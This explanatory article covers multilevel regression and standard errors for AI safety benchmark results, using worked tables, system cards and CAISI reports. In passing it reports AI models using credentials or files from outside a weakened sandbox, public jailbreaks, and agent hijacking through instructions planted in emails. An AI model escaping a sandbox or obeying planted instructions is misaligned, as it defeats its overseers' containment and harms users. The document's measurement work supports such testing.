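# Multilevel regression for summarising AI safety benchmarks: many models, the same items, repeated runs

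## Scores, items, models and runs: the terms and the problem

Multilevel regression, also called mixed-effects or hierarchical regression, is a statistical method for data that come in groups, such as pupils in the same school or repeated blood tests on the same patient. Results within a group tend to resemble one another, and the method estimates how much of the variation is between groups and how much is within them. In *Multilevel Metamodels*, Gilbert and Miratrix (2024) proposed using it to summarise simulation studies, which are computer experiments that compare statistical methods on artificial data.

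A safety benchmark is a collection of prompts that test whether an AI model behaves safely, for instance whether it refuses to help with a crime. Evaluators give the same prompts to many AI models, sometimes several times, and a judge (often another AI model) decides whether each answer was safe. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual published result is one overall score for each AI model. The table of judgements behind those scores looks much like the output of a simulation study, so the multilevel regression used for such studies might summarise it better than a plain average with a textbook error bar. That depends on how the table's entries are related and what the summary is meant to describe.

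### A small results table

Suppose an evaluator tests three AI models, A, B and C, on four harmful prompts, called items. Two items concern cybercrime and two concern misinformation, and each of these groups is a task. A run is one attempt by one AI model at one item, and every AI model gets two runs at each item. In the invented results below, 1 marks an unsafe answer and 0 a safe one.

| Item | Task | AI model A | AI model B | AI model C | Unsafe runs |
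|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybercrime | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 5 of 6 |
| 2 | Cybercrime | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 of 6 |
| 3 | Misinformation | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 of 6 |
| 4 | Misinformation | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 of 6 |
| All items | | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 9 of 24 |

The violation rate is the share of runs that end in an unsafe answer. It is 2/8 (25%) for A, 3/8 (37.5%) for B and 4/8 (50%) for C. A leaderboard would show these three rates and rank A as the safest, but the totals hide B's better record on cybercrime, where one run in four was unsafe, compared with two in four for A. Stewart and colleagues raise the same problem with real safety scores, where two AI models with equal totals can differ sharply on a particular kind of behaviour.

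Real tables have many more rows and often fewer runs. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 AI models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in all, with one run per pairing of AI model and item. Many of the items were like item 4 or its opposite. Nearly every AI model passed them, or nearly every one failed, so they did little to distinguish the AI models.

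### Why the entries are not independent

Two observations are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The 24 entries in the example are not independent, partly because the AI models are tested on the same items and partly because each AI model is tested on each item more than once.

An evaluator who sees A fail item 1 has reason to expect B and C to fail it too. Five of the six runs on that item were unsafe, against none on item 4. The same pattern appears in real data, though the clearest measurements come from tests of knowledge and reasoning, not safety. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. When two different models each answered the same question once, their errors had a correlation of 0.59. (Correlation measures how closely two quantities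 move together on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.) The cause is still unknown. Similar training text, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key would each produce such a correlation, although an audit of the key ruled out mistakes as the main source.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI models often give the same wrong answer. In one collection of results, two AI models with no publicly stated connection gave matching answers to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Agreement was higher between AI models from the same developer, and also between accurate AI models. The study of numerical estimates, however, could not distinguish AI models of the same family from the rest, so it is not safe to assume that AI models from the same developer are always more alike.

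Repeated runs resemble each other even more. In the example, the two runs agree in 9 of the 12 pairings of AI model and item. If each run were an independent draw at the AI model's overall violation rate, we would expect between six and seven agreements. In the numerical-estimate data, the errors in two answers by the same AI model to the same question had a correlation of 0.91.

Repeated runs of the same item on the same AI model can still give different results. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open AI models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the AI model, the judge's verdict varied across the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, which should remove chance, the verdict changed between seeds for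 5% to 12% of prompts. Larsen attributes this to small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge.

The general measure of such resemblance is the correlation within groups, or intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variance that members of a group have in common. At 0, two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups. At 1, all results in a group are identical, so a second result from that group adds no information.

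### Standard errors and confidence intervals

A measured violation rate is one of many that the same evaluation could have produced by chance. The standard error describes how much the estimate would typically vary if the evaluation were repeated. A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and over many repetitions, 95% of such intervals should contain the true value. The proportion that actually do is called the coverage.

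For a rate *p* from *n* independent observations, the textbook standard error is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For A's eight runs, this gives √(0.25 × 0.75 / 8) = 0.153, or about 15 percentage points. But A gave the same verdict twice on every item, so its eight runs hold no more information about the range of possible prompts than one run per item would. If the evaluator averages the two runs on each item and uses the four averages (1, 0, 0 and 0) instead, the standard error rises to 25 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling several answers to one question as if they were independent draws, because this gives a wrong standard error.

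Even the standard error of 25 points is not very reliable. It implies a 95% interval from −24% to 74%, but a violation rate cannot be negative. The usual interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations come to follow a bell curve. Four observations are far too few for this, so the four-item table is useful only for showing the arithmetic. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with smaller datasets. An AI model that answered every item safely would receive a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its violation rate is known exactly.

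Dependence can also make a comparison more precise. C's violation rate is 25 points higher than A's, and an evaluator who treats the two rates as independent gets a standard error of 32 points for that difference. Subtracting A's average from C's on each item gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the standard error of the mean of these differences is only 14 points, because the subtraction removes the difficulty that the two AI models share.

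The same subtraction barely helps with A and B, where the standard error falls from 35 points to 31. B was unsafe both times on item 3, where A was safe both times, but A did worse than B on item 1. This is an item-by-model interaction, meaning that different items are hard for different AI models. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) state in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* that a task that is equally hard for all AI models doesn't affect the comparison between them, provided they all take it, whereas an interaction can change which model ranks higher.

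### Fixed effects, random effects and variance components

A regression can estimate a separate quantity for each item (fixed effects), or it can treat the items' difficulties as draws from a common distribution and estimate the spread of that distribution (random effects). An evaluator analysing the example would probably give A, B and C fixed effects, because readers want to know about those three systems by name. The items would get random effects, because few readers care about item 3 in particular. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) likewise used regressions that gave each prompt a random intercept, meaning a baseline of its own drawn from a common distribution, to account for repeated observations of the same prompt under different conditions.

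Gelman (2005), in *Analysis of variance*, collected five definitions of fixed and random effects from the statistical literature and found them incompatible, so the same factor can be fixed under one definition and random under another. Gelman would estimate every batch of effects as random and distinguish instead between using the results to describe the existing levels of a factor (these four items) and using them to describe new levels (items that nobody has written yet).

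Random effects split the total variance into variance components, one for each source. The classical calculation for a balanced table, applied to the 24 entries and ignoring the division into tasks, gives the following components.

| Source of variation | Estimated variance component |
|---|---|
| Runs | 0.125 |
| Items | 0.097 |
| Item-by-model interaction | 0.056 |
| AI models | 0 |

Scores from two AI models on the same item share only the item component, so their correlation is that component divided by the total variance, 0.097/0.278 = 0.35. Scores from two runs of one AI model on the same item also share the interaction, which raises their correlation to 0.55.

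The estimated variance for AI models is zero, despite violation rates of 25%, 37.5% and 50%, because the raw estimate is slightly negative and convention sets it to zero. The spread between the three rates is no wider than interaction and run-to-run chance would produce among equally safe AI models, so the leaderboard order in this example could easily be an accident.

Separating the run component from the interaction requires at least two runs in some cells. With one run per cell, an unsafe answer might reflect a lasting weakness of that AI model on that item or just chance in that run, and we cannot tell which from the table. Hardy and colleagues had to leave the two sources combined when they analysed public leaderboards of AI agents, because repeated runs of the same combination are rare there.

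### Two target scores

An evaluator may want to know how often an AI model answers unsafely on the exact items in the benchmark, or how often it would do so on other prompts of the same kind. The first is the fixed-benchmark score, which is the model's expected score on those items, and the second is the generalised score. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

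For AI model B, the plain average estimates both scores at 37.5%, but their standard errors differ. The standard error of the fixed-benchmark score includes only run-to-run variation, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same four prompts. B's two runs disagreed on one of the four items, which gives a standard error of 12.5 points. The standard error of the generalised score is larger, at 24 points, because a repeat might use four different prompts. For A, whose runs never disagreed, the estimated standard error of the fixed-benchmark score is zero, mostly because two runs are too few to reveal any variation. Running the same four prompts another hundred times would remove almost all the uncertainty in the fixed-benchmark scores, but the generalised scores would remain uncertain because the evaluator would still have tried only four prompts.

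The choice can change the conclusion. According to NIST's summary of the report, two AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that counting only run-to-run noise is right when only those particular questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions, but that most evaluations aim to measure something broader. Others dispute how far an evaluator may generalise from items that were not randomly sampled.

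### The same table in a simulation study

Statisticians who compare methods end up with a table of similar shape. In a simulation study, researchers generate artificial datasets by random sampling from a process they control, so they know the true answer, and then apply the methods under comparison, here called estimators (Morris, White and Crowther, 2017, *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*). Gilbert and Miratrix give the example of simulating a randomised trial many times under different conditions, such as a larger sample or a stronger treatment effect, and analysing every simulated dataset with three estimators of that effect. A dataset corresponds to an item, an estimator to an AI model, and a condition, which covers many datasets, to a task. As with benchmark items, results from the same dataset depend on one another, because an extreme outlier in the dataset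 distorts all three estimates. Repeated runs have no counterpart in this example, because each estimator always returns the same result for the same dataset. The datasets also differ from benchmark items in that a computer draws them at random from a known process, whereas people write, collect and select the prompts in a benchmark.

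## How evaluation reports summarise their scores

Evaluators who turn a table of results into one score must choose what to average and in what order. Suppose an AI model answers unsafely on 10% of 400 prompts about cybercrime and on 50% of 50 prompts about weapons. The average over all 450 prompts is about 14%, because most of the prompts are about cybercrime. The average of the two task rates is 30%. Either figure could be right, depending on whether the evaluator cares about prompts or kinds of harm, and each has its own standard error. Published reports make this choice differently and do not always explain it.

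### System cards

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new AI model and its pre-release tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 opens with a summary that compares the AI model with its predecessor, Opus 5, mostly topic by topic. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. On election integrity, Anthropic says its results were slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". That phrase can refer to the error of each score or of the difference between the scores, and the error of the difference can be much smaller when both AI models answer the same items.

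The number of items matters just as much. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put its AI models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. With only 100 independent scenarios per AI model, the gap between 39% and 3.1% would be about seven standard errors. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per AI model to reach 1.96 standard errors. So the improvement on Mythos 5 is almost certainly real, but the order of the two newer AI models means very little unless the test was that large.

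Anthropic reports the number of items for one of its capability tests. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3%, which Pogorelec reports as a relative increase of 10.2%. The difference is 8.3 percentage points, and readers can calculate a standard error of about 1.2 points by assuming that the vulnerabilities are independent. If many of them come from the same few programs, the true standard error is larger.

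Anthropic's broadest alignment test has a more complicated structure. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per AI model from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, or roughly two sessions per scenario. One AI model, the investigator, probes the model under test, and another scores the tested model's behaviour on about 30 dimensions. Because the investigator can take each conversation in a different direction, two sessions on one scenario differ for more reasons than two ordinary runs of one prompt, but they still share the scenario. If their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would be 22% larger than the formula for independent sessions gives.

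Other figures in system cards come from real use. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that one kind of misbehaviour occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one job. An agent that misbehaves once in every job of 200 completions has a rate of 0.5% per completion and 100% per job. A rate per completion is therefore not comparable with a rate per scenario, such as the 3.1% from the sandbox test.

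### How CAISI builds its capability score

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Its method comes from item response theory (IRT), which exam boards use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answer sheets. CAISI (2026) explained the method in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese AI model with downloadable weights.

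The input is a table of results for 35 AI models on the questions of 16 benchmarks, which cover cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI assigns each AI model *i* an unknown ability θᵢ and each question *j* an unknown difficulty δⱼ. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

An AI model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the fit, so the zero point of the scale is set by convention.

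In its DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Two of the mathematics benchmarks have 30 and 58 problems, so each problem in the shorter one counts almost twice as much as one in the longer. This weighting is closer to the one that gives 30% in the opening example than to the one that gives 14%.

CAISI reports the fitted abilities on a scale like that of chess ratings. On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) by ten, so a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). For a 200-point lead, the factor is 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

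DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, these scores imply a chance of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5. On a harder task, where DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10% chance, they imply 26% for Opus 4.6 and 61% for GPT-5.5. A given difference in score always multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, but the change in percentage points depends on the difficulty of the task.

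CAISI also plots the scores against release dates and fits trend lines to the AI models that set a new record for their country. It concluded from these that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

In this one-parameter version of IRT, an AI model's fitted ability rises with its weighted average score, so if every AI model had answered every question, the weighted averages alone would have given CAISI the same ranking. IRT adds a common scale for AI models that took different tests. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, has no score on the abstract-reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems, but it still received an overall score of 749. CAISI ran only some of a set of hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro, and also used the fit to estimate its score on the full set, which was 32%.

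This convenience depends on a strong assumption. The formula has no item-by-model interaction, so two AI models' odds of success should differ by the same factor on every question. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) do not seem to fit this assumption, even within cybersecurity. On ExploitBench, which tests whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, GPT-5.5 only narrowly beat Opus 4.8, by 40.7% to 38.1%. On the hacking challenges, it led by 70.5% to 48.4%. CAISI fits a separate scale for cybersecurity, which helps account for differences between domains but cannot show differences within one.

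The assumption matters most when an AI model has taken few of the tests. When the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, another Chinese AI model, they estimated its overall cyber capability from the 41 tasks of ExploitBench alone. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) warn that this widens the confidence interval. But the extra width reflects only the small number of tasks. If Kimi K3 were unusually good or bad at writing exploits compared with other hacking work, the score would be off by an amount that the fitted formula cannot represent.

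### Safeguards and agent security

CAISI reports its safety results in separate charts and leaves them out of the capability score. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 with system-level safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. It switched the safeguards on for the safeguard and security tests, as they are for the public, so the two sets of results for "GPT-5.5" describe different systems.

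The cyber safeguard test consists of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose. The score is the share of answers that other AI models judged fully compliant. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI also gave it ten ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it completed, up to a limit of 300, before it refused or a safeguard blocked it. It never refused any of these tasks. So GLM-5.2's safeguards respond to openly malicious wording but do little against the same kind of work presented as an ordinary technical job.

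Some of these scores are maximums. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a refusal) on the cyber requests and reported the most effective one for each AI model. This is sensible because a real attacker would use whatever works best, but the highest of many noisy results tends to be too high. If 30 jailbreaks each had a true success rate of 10%, and their results on 30 requests were independent, the highest observed success rate would average 22%.

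CAISI guards against this in its test of agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task. CAISI chose the best of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another, for four attacker tasks and three places to hide the instructions. It describes no such split for the cyber jailbreaks. In a further hijacking test, which used software that kept searching for better attacks, CAISI ran the search five times on a single attacker task and plotted the median success rate with the interquartile range (the middle half of the results). This shows how much the outcome depends on luck in the search, but nothing about other attacker tasks.

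The joint assessment of Kimi K3 has an even more extreme case of many runs on few items. UK AISI and CAISI gave the AI model ten attempts at one simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once. With one success in ten attempts, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 44.5%. The result also covers only one network, which UK AISI and CAISI say had no active defenders.

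### What "plus or minus" means

CAISI uses the symbol ± for different quantities in different reports. In the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the capability score is 800 ± 28, and CAISI states that the 28 marks a 95% confidence interval. In the GLM-5.2 report, the score on the hacking challenges is 39.3 ± 2.9. The table does not define the 2.9, but the error bars in the matching chart are standard errors, and the textbook formula for a standard error gives 2.9 for one attempt at each of the 285 challenges. The 95% interval would be about twice as wide, at ± 5.7.

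Other figures in the same table suggest that CAISI pooled repeated runs. GLM-5.2 scored 95.5 ± 1.4 on a set of 55 school mathematics problems. One pass over 55 problems cannot produce 95.5%, since 52 correct answers make 94.5% and 53 make 96.4%. Four passes can, if 210 of the 220 answers are correct, and the standard error for 220 independent answers then rounds to the printed 1.4. The scores of the other four AI models on this test also fit four passes. CAISI does not state the number of runs, so four is an inference from these figures.

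If it is right, the printed error may be too small for drawing conclusions about similar problems. GLM-5.2 would have given ten wrong answers. The standard error based on the 55 problem averages would be 1.3 points, about the same as the printed one, if those answers were spread over ten different problems, but 2.7 points if they all fell on the same three. GPT-5.5's score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on a set of 30 mathematics problems is a published example of the misleading zero error mentioned earlier.

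The standard error printed with a score also leaves out variation from changes in how the test is run. In CAISI's report of July 8, 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench. In the UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, first released on July 23, the same model scored 24%. The gap is almost three times the printed standard error. Neither document explains the gap, which could come from a different token limit, scoring rule or software set-up.

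The paper on the safety benchmark HarnessRisk is more explicit about its figure. It reports the standard deviation of the overall scores from three runs with different random seeds, and states that this is not a standard error. The standard deviation describes how much single scores vary, not how uncertain their average is. For example, scores of 10%, 12% and 14% have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the standard error of their average is 2/√3, or 1.2 points. Because three scores give only a rough idea of the spread, the 95% interval for the average is wide, at about 5 points to either side. This interval covers only the fixed-benchmark score, because all three runs use the same items.

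Repeating every item is expensive, and SkillSafetyBench repeated runs only for a targeted subset. Some repeats are much better than none, because Larsen found that verdicts on safety prompts change from run to run. But the subset can represent the rest of the benchmark only if its verdicts vary about as much as those on the other items. Evaluators who choose borderline cases to repeat will overestimate the run-to-run variation, and those who choose clear failures will probably underestimate it.

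### Miller's recommendations and an objection to them

Miller's 2024 paper on error bars already discusses much of this trouble. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a larger, unseen population, so the goal is to estimate the generalised score. Miller recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score and calculate in advance how many questions they need to detect a difference of a given size.

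Miller recommends clustered standard errors when questions come in related groups. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misinterprets the passage may get most of them wrong. The clustered formula starts from the ordinary variance of the average and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group. The term is positive when both scores lie on the same side of the average. If all groups have *m* questions and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 17 questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is nine, so the standard error triples. Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times the ordinary ones on some popular tests.

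For comparisons, Miller recommends paired differences, the item-by-item subtraction applied earlier to AI models A and C. If the two scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and the AI models' question scores have correlation *r*, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* · SE_A · SE_B)

Miller reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading AI models' question scores on popular tests. Suppose two models differ by 2 points and each score has a standard error of 1 point. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the evaluator would call the result within the margin of error. Pairing the scores by question, with a correlation of 0.7, lowers that standard error to 0.8 points and makes the same gap statistically significant. Readers cannot make this calculation from the two scores and their separate error bars, because it requires the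 results for each question.

Some statisticians think Miller reinvents a small part of what regression software already does. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk at the New York Data Science & AI Conference, called Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic and not especially good statistical methodology". Both work at Posit, which makes software for the R programming language. They point out that generalized linear models, a family of regressions for outcomes such as yes-or-no answers, counts and ordered grades, have existed for half a century and handle nearly every variation of the problem.

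Kuhn and Couch's example has 25 programming tasks in R, three AI models and three runs per task, with each answer graded incorrect, partly correct or correct. Miller's formulas would require turning these grades into numbers, for instance by counting a partly correct answer as half. Kuhn and Couch instead used a regression for ordered grades, with a fixed effect for each AI model and a random intercept for each task. It estimates how the odds of a better grade differ between AI models. Claude 4 Sonnet's odds were 1.73 times those of GPT 4.1, with an interval from 0.92 to 3.26. Gemini 2.5 Pro's were almost the same as GPT 4.1's. A Bayesian version of the regression gave a 92.1% probability that Claude 4 Sonnet was better than GPT 4.1, which Kuhn and Couch find much easier to interpret than a confidence interval.

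The slides label the first interval as 95%, but it fits the p-value beside it (0.156) only if it is a 90% interval. The 95% interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.7. Both intervals include 1, which means no difference, so the conclusion is unchanged.

The objection is fair as far as flexibility goes. A regression can compare many AI models at once and estimate each task's difficulty, and an interval computed on the scale of odds can't go below zero or above 100%. NIST's 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation also favours regression. The formula for CAISI's capability score is already a logistic regression, with one term for the AI model and one for the question.

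But the regression in the talk has no item-by-model interaction, so it treats three runs of Claude 4 Sonnet on one task as independent after adjusting for the task's general difficulty. If Claude 4 Sonnet is consistently weak on particular tasks, the interval will be too narrow. Miller's paired differences avoid this problem without an extra term, because each task contributes a single difference and the spread of those differences includes the interaction.

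The following table lists the main practices by what they average and which target they imply.

| Source | Averaged over | Repeats | Uncertainty reported | Implied target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, monitoring of Mythos 5.1 | Completions in use | None | Upper limit on the rate | Behaviour in the monitored use |
| CAISI, capability score | Questions, with equal weight per benchmark and domain | Not stated | 95% confidence interval | One general ability behind all the tasks |
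| CAISI, single benchmarks | Questions and, apparently, pooled runs | Vary by benchmark, judging by the scores | Standard error | Unclear where runs are pooled |
| CAISI, hijacking with public attacks | Attacker tasks and hiding places, using the best of 31 attacks | Not stated | Standard error | Resistance to the best known attack |
| CAISI, hijacking with searched attacks | One attacker task | 5 searches | Median and interquartile range | Resistance to a search of a given length |
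| UK AISI / CAISI, network attack | Attempts at one simulated network | 10 | None (average step and number of successes) | Performance on that network |
| HarnessRisk | Overall scores from different seeds | 3 | Standard deviation | Fixed-benchmark score |
| Miller's recommendation | Runs within each question, then questions | Recommended | Standard error, clustered where needed | Generalised score |
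| Kuhn and Couch | Tasks and runs, through a regression | 3 | Interval for the odds ratio | Difference between AI models on similar tasks |

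## Multilevel regression of simulation results

Engineers were already summarising computer simulations in the 1970s by regressing a simulation's output on its settings, and they called the fitted model a metamodel. *Tutorial* (Barton, 2022) credits Robert Blanning with the term and Jack Kleijnen with making it popular. Industrial simulations were often slow, so an analyst would run one at a few settings, fit a metamodel and use it to predict the results at other settings.

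In Barton's example, one customer joins a queue every minute on average. Barton simulates 5,000 customers at each of six mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95 minutes, repeats this three times, and fits a straight line to the average waiting times. The line is −44.19 + 61.42*x*, where *x* is the mean service time. At 0.7 minutes it predicts an impossible wait of −1.2 minutes. Waiting times rise slowly at first and then steeply as the server nears full capacity, so a straight line would fit poorly even with more simulations.

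### Common random numbers

Kleijnen (2007), in *Regression Models and Experimental Designs*, writes a metamodel for a similar queue as

*y* = β₀ + β₁λ + β₂μ + *e*

Here *y* is the average wait, λ is the customer arrival rate, μ is the service rate, and the βs are coefficients. The residual *e* combines errors in the form of the regression with chance variation from the simulation's random numbers. The usual standard errors require independent residuals, but Kleijnen points out that common random numbers make the residuals dependent.

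The method of common random numbers uses the same sequence of random numbers in simulations with different settings. Two versions of a simulated queue then have the same busy and quiet periods, so their waiting times tend to rise and fall together. This makes the difference in waiting times easier to measure, just as giving two AI models the same items makes their scores easier to compare.

In 1978 Schruben and Margolin published a strategy for assigning random-number sequences to simulation runs so that the metamodel's coefficients would be more precise. Gill, Warne and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Simulation Design for Generalized Linear Models*, write the corresponding regression as

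*Y*ᵢ = **f**(**x**ᵢ)ᵀ**β** + γᵢ + εᵢ

*Y*ᵢ is the output of run *i* and **x**ᵢ holds its settings. The function **f** turns the settings into regression terms, such as squares and products, and **β** holds their coefficients. γᵢ is a random effect of the run's random-number sequence, and εᵢ is the remaining noise. Two runs with the same sequence share γ, so their outputs are positively correlated. The strategy also uses mirror-image sequences, in which high numbers replace low ones, to produce negative correlations.

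Nozari, Arnold and Pegden then gave formulas for estimates, tests and confidence intervals for this regression in *Statistical Analysis for Use with the Schruben and Margolin Correlation Induction Strategy* (1987). *Validation of Simulation Analysis Methods for the Schruben-Margolin Correlation-Induction Strategy* (1992) added a procedure for checking the assumptions, including whether the outputs have the correlations the strategy is meant to produce. A later thesis, *Statistical analysis under the Schruben-Margolin correlation induction strategy*, notes that the formulas fail if no noise remains after accounting for the shared random numbers.

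Gilbert and Miratrix could identify only three existing examples of a multilevel metamodel. If any metamodel with a random effect for a group of runs counts as multilevel, this history shows that the idea is much older and more common than they suggest. But Schruben and Margolin wanted a more precise description of how one system responds to its settings. Their regression does not compare statistical methods on the same datasets, and it has no random slopes to let the difference between methods vary across conditions. Gilbert and Miratrix's count is more plausible if it includes only metamodels that do both, which are also the ones that resemble a safety benchmark.

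### How statisticians treated their own simulations

Statisticians seldom applied such methods to their own simulation studies. Harwell, Kohli and Peralta (2017), in *Experimental Design and Data Analysis in Computer Simulation Studies*, quote a 1975 complaint that statisticians, "who, of all people, should know better", neglect experimental design and rarely analyse their simulation results. The 2017 paper's own survey of 371 simulation studies in six statistics journals from 1985 to 2012 found little change. Fewer than 5% of the studies had an identifiable experimental design, and practically all relied on looking at the results by eye.

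Readers can miss important patterns in a large table of results. Chipman and Bingham (2021), in *Let's practice what we preach*, reanalysed a published comparison of four statistical tests. The comparison reported 432 false-positive rates, one for each combination of test, direction of the test, sample size and two features of the population. In one condition, a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% had a rate of 2.1% when used to test for a lower mean and 10.5% when used to test for a higher one. In Chipman and Bingham's analysis of variance, this interaction between test and direction accounts for half of the total variation in the 432 rates, while the choice of test alone accounts for 12%. Ranking the four tests by their average rates would therefore leave out most of what a user needs to know.

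Every effect in that analysis is fixed, so it describes only the conditions the researchers chose to simulate. Skrondal argued in 2000 that the choice of conditions often limits how far simulation results generalise. As Harwell and colleagues explain, Skrondal's remedy was to simulate more conditions and save effort by not estimating complicated interactions. Gilbert and Miratrix share this concern but address it in the analysis, by estimating how much the results vary between conditions.

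### Ordinary regression on averaged results

The three estimators in Gilbert and Miratrix's randomised-trial example differ in how they use background information about the participants. In a trial of a reading programme, one such piece of information, or covariate, might be each pupil's score on an earlier test. The unadjusted estimator ignores that score and compares the average outcomes of treated and untreated pupils. The adjusted estimator is a regression that includes the score. The interacted estimator also lets the effect of the programme depend on that score.

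Each simulation condition combines several settings, such as 300 participants and a true effect of 0.2. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. To measure it, a researcher can record 100 for each dataset in which an estimator detects the effect and 0 for each dataset in which it doesn't. The average over a condition's datasets is the estimator's power in percent.

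The simplest metamodel is an ordinary regression on these averages:

*Ȳ*ᵢₖ = β₀ + β₁·*adjusted*ᵢ + β₂·*interacted*ᵢ + **X**ₖ**Γ** + εᵢₖ

*Ȳ*ᵢₖ is the average for estimator *i* in condition *k*. The variables *adjusted* and *interacted* each equal 1 for the estimator they are named after and 0 for the others, so β₁ and β₂ are the average differences between those estimators and the unadjusted one. **X**ₖ contains the settings of condition *k*, and **Γ** contains their coefficients. β₀ is the level of the unadjusted estimator when all the settings are at their reference values. The residual εᵢₖ has variance σ².

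If two of the three estimators supply *n* averages in total, half each, the ordinary standard error of the difference between them is 2σ/√*n*. This formula treats the averages as independent, but they share conditions and datasets. Some conditions are easier for all three estimators than the regression predicts from the conditions' settings, for instance because the contributions of a large sample and a large effect don't simply add. A lucky or unlucky dataset also affects all three estimators.

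### A random intercept for each condition

The two-level version gives each condition its own baseline:

*Ȳ*ᵢₖ = β₀ₖ + β₁·*adjusted*ᵢ + β₂·*interacted*ᵢ + εᵢₖ

β₀ₖ = γ₀ + **X**ₖ**Γ** + ν₀ₖ

The baseline β₀ₖ is the sum of a general level γ₀, a random intercept ν₀ₖ, and the part that the settings predict. The regression treats the random intercepts as draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ψ₀². A condition that is easier for all three estimators than its settings predict has a positive ν₀ₖ.

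Multilevel regression gives smaller standard errors than ordinary regression here, although many people believe it always gives larger ones. When a condition is unexpectedly easy, the averages of all three estimators rise together, and the shared increase cancels when we subtract one average from another. Ordinary regression leaves this variation between conditions in the residual, whereas the two-level version moves it into ψ₀². The formula for the standard error of the difference is still 2σ/√*n*, but σ² is now only the variance within conditions. Since ψ₀² cannot be negative, the standard error can only shrink or stay the same.

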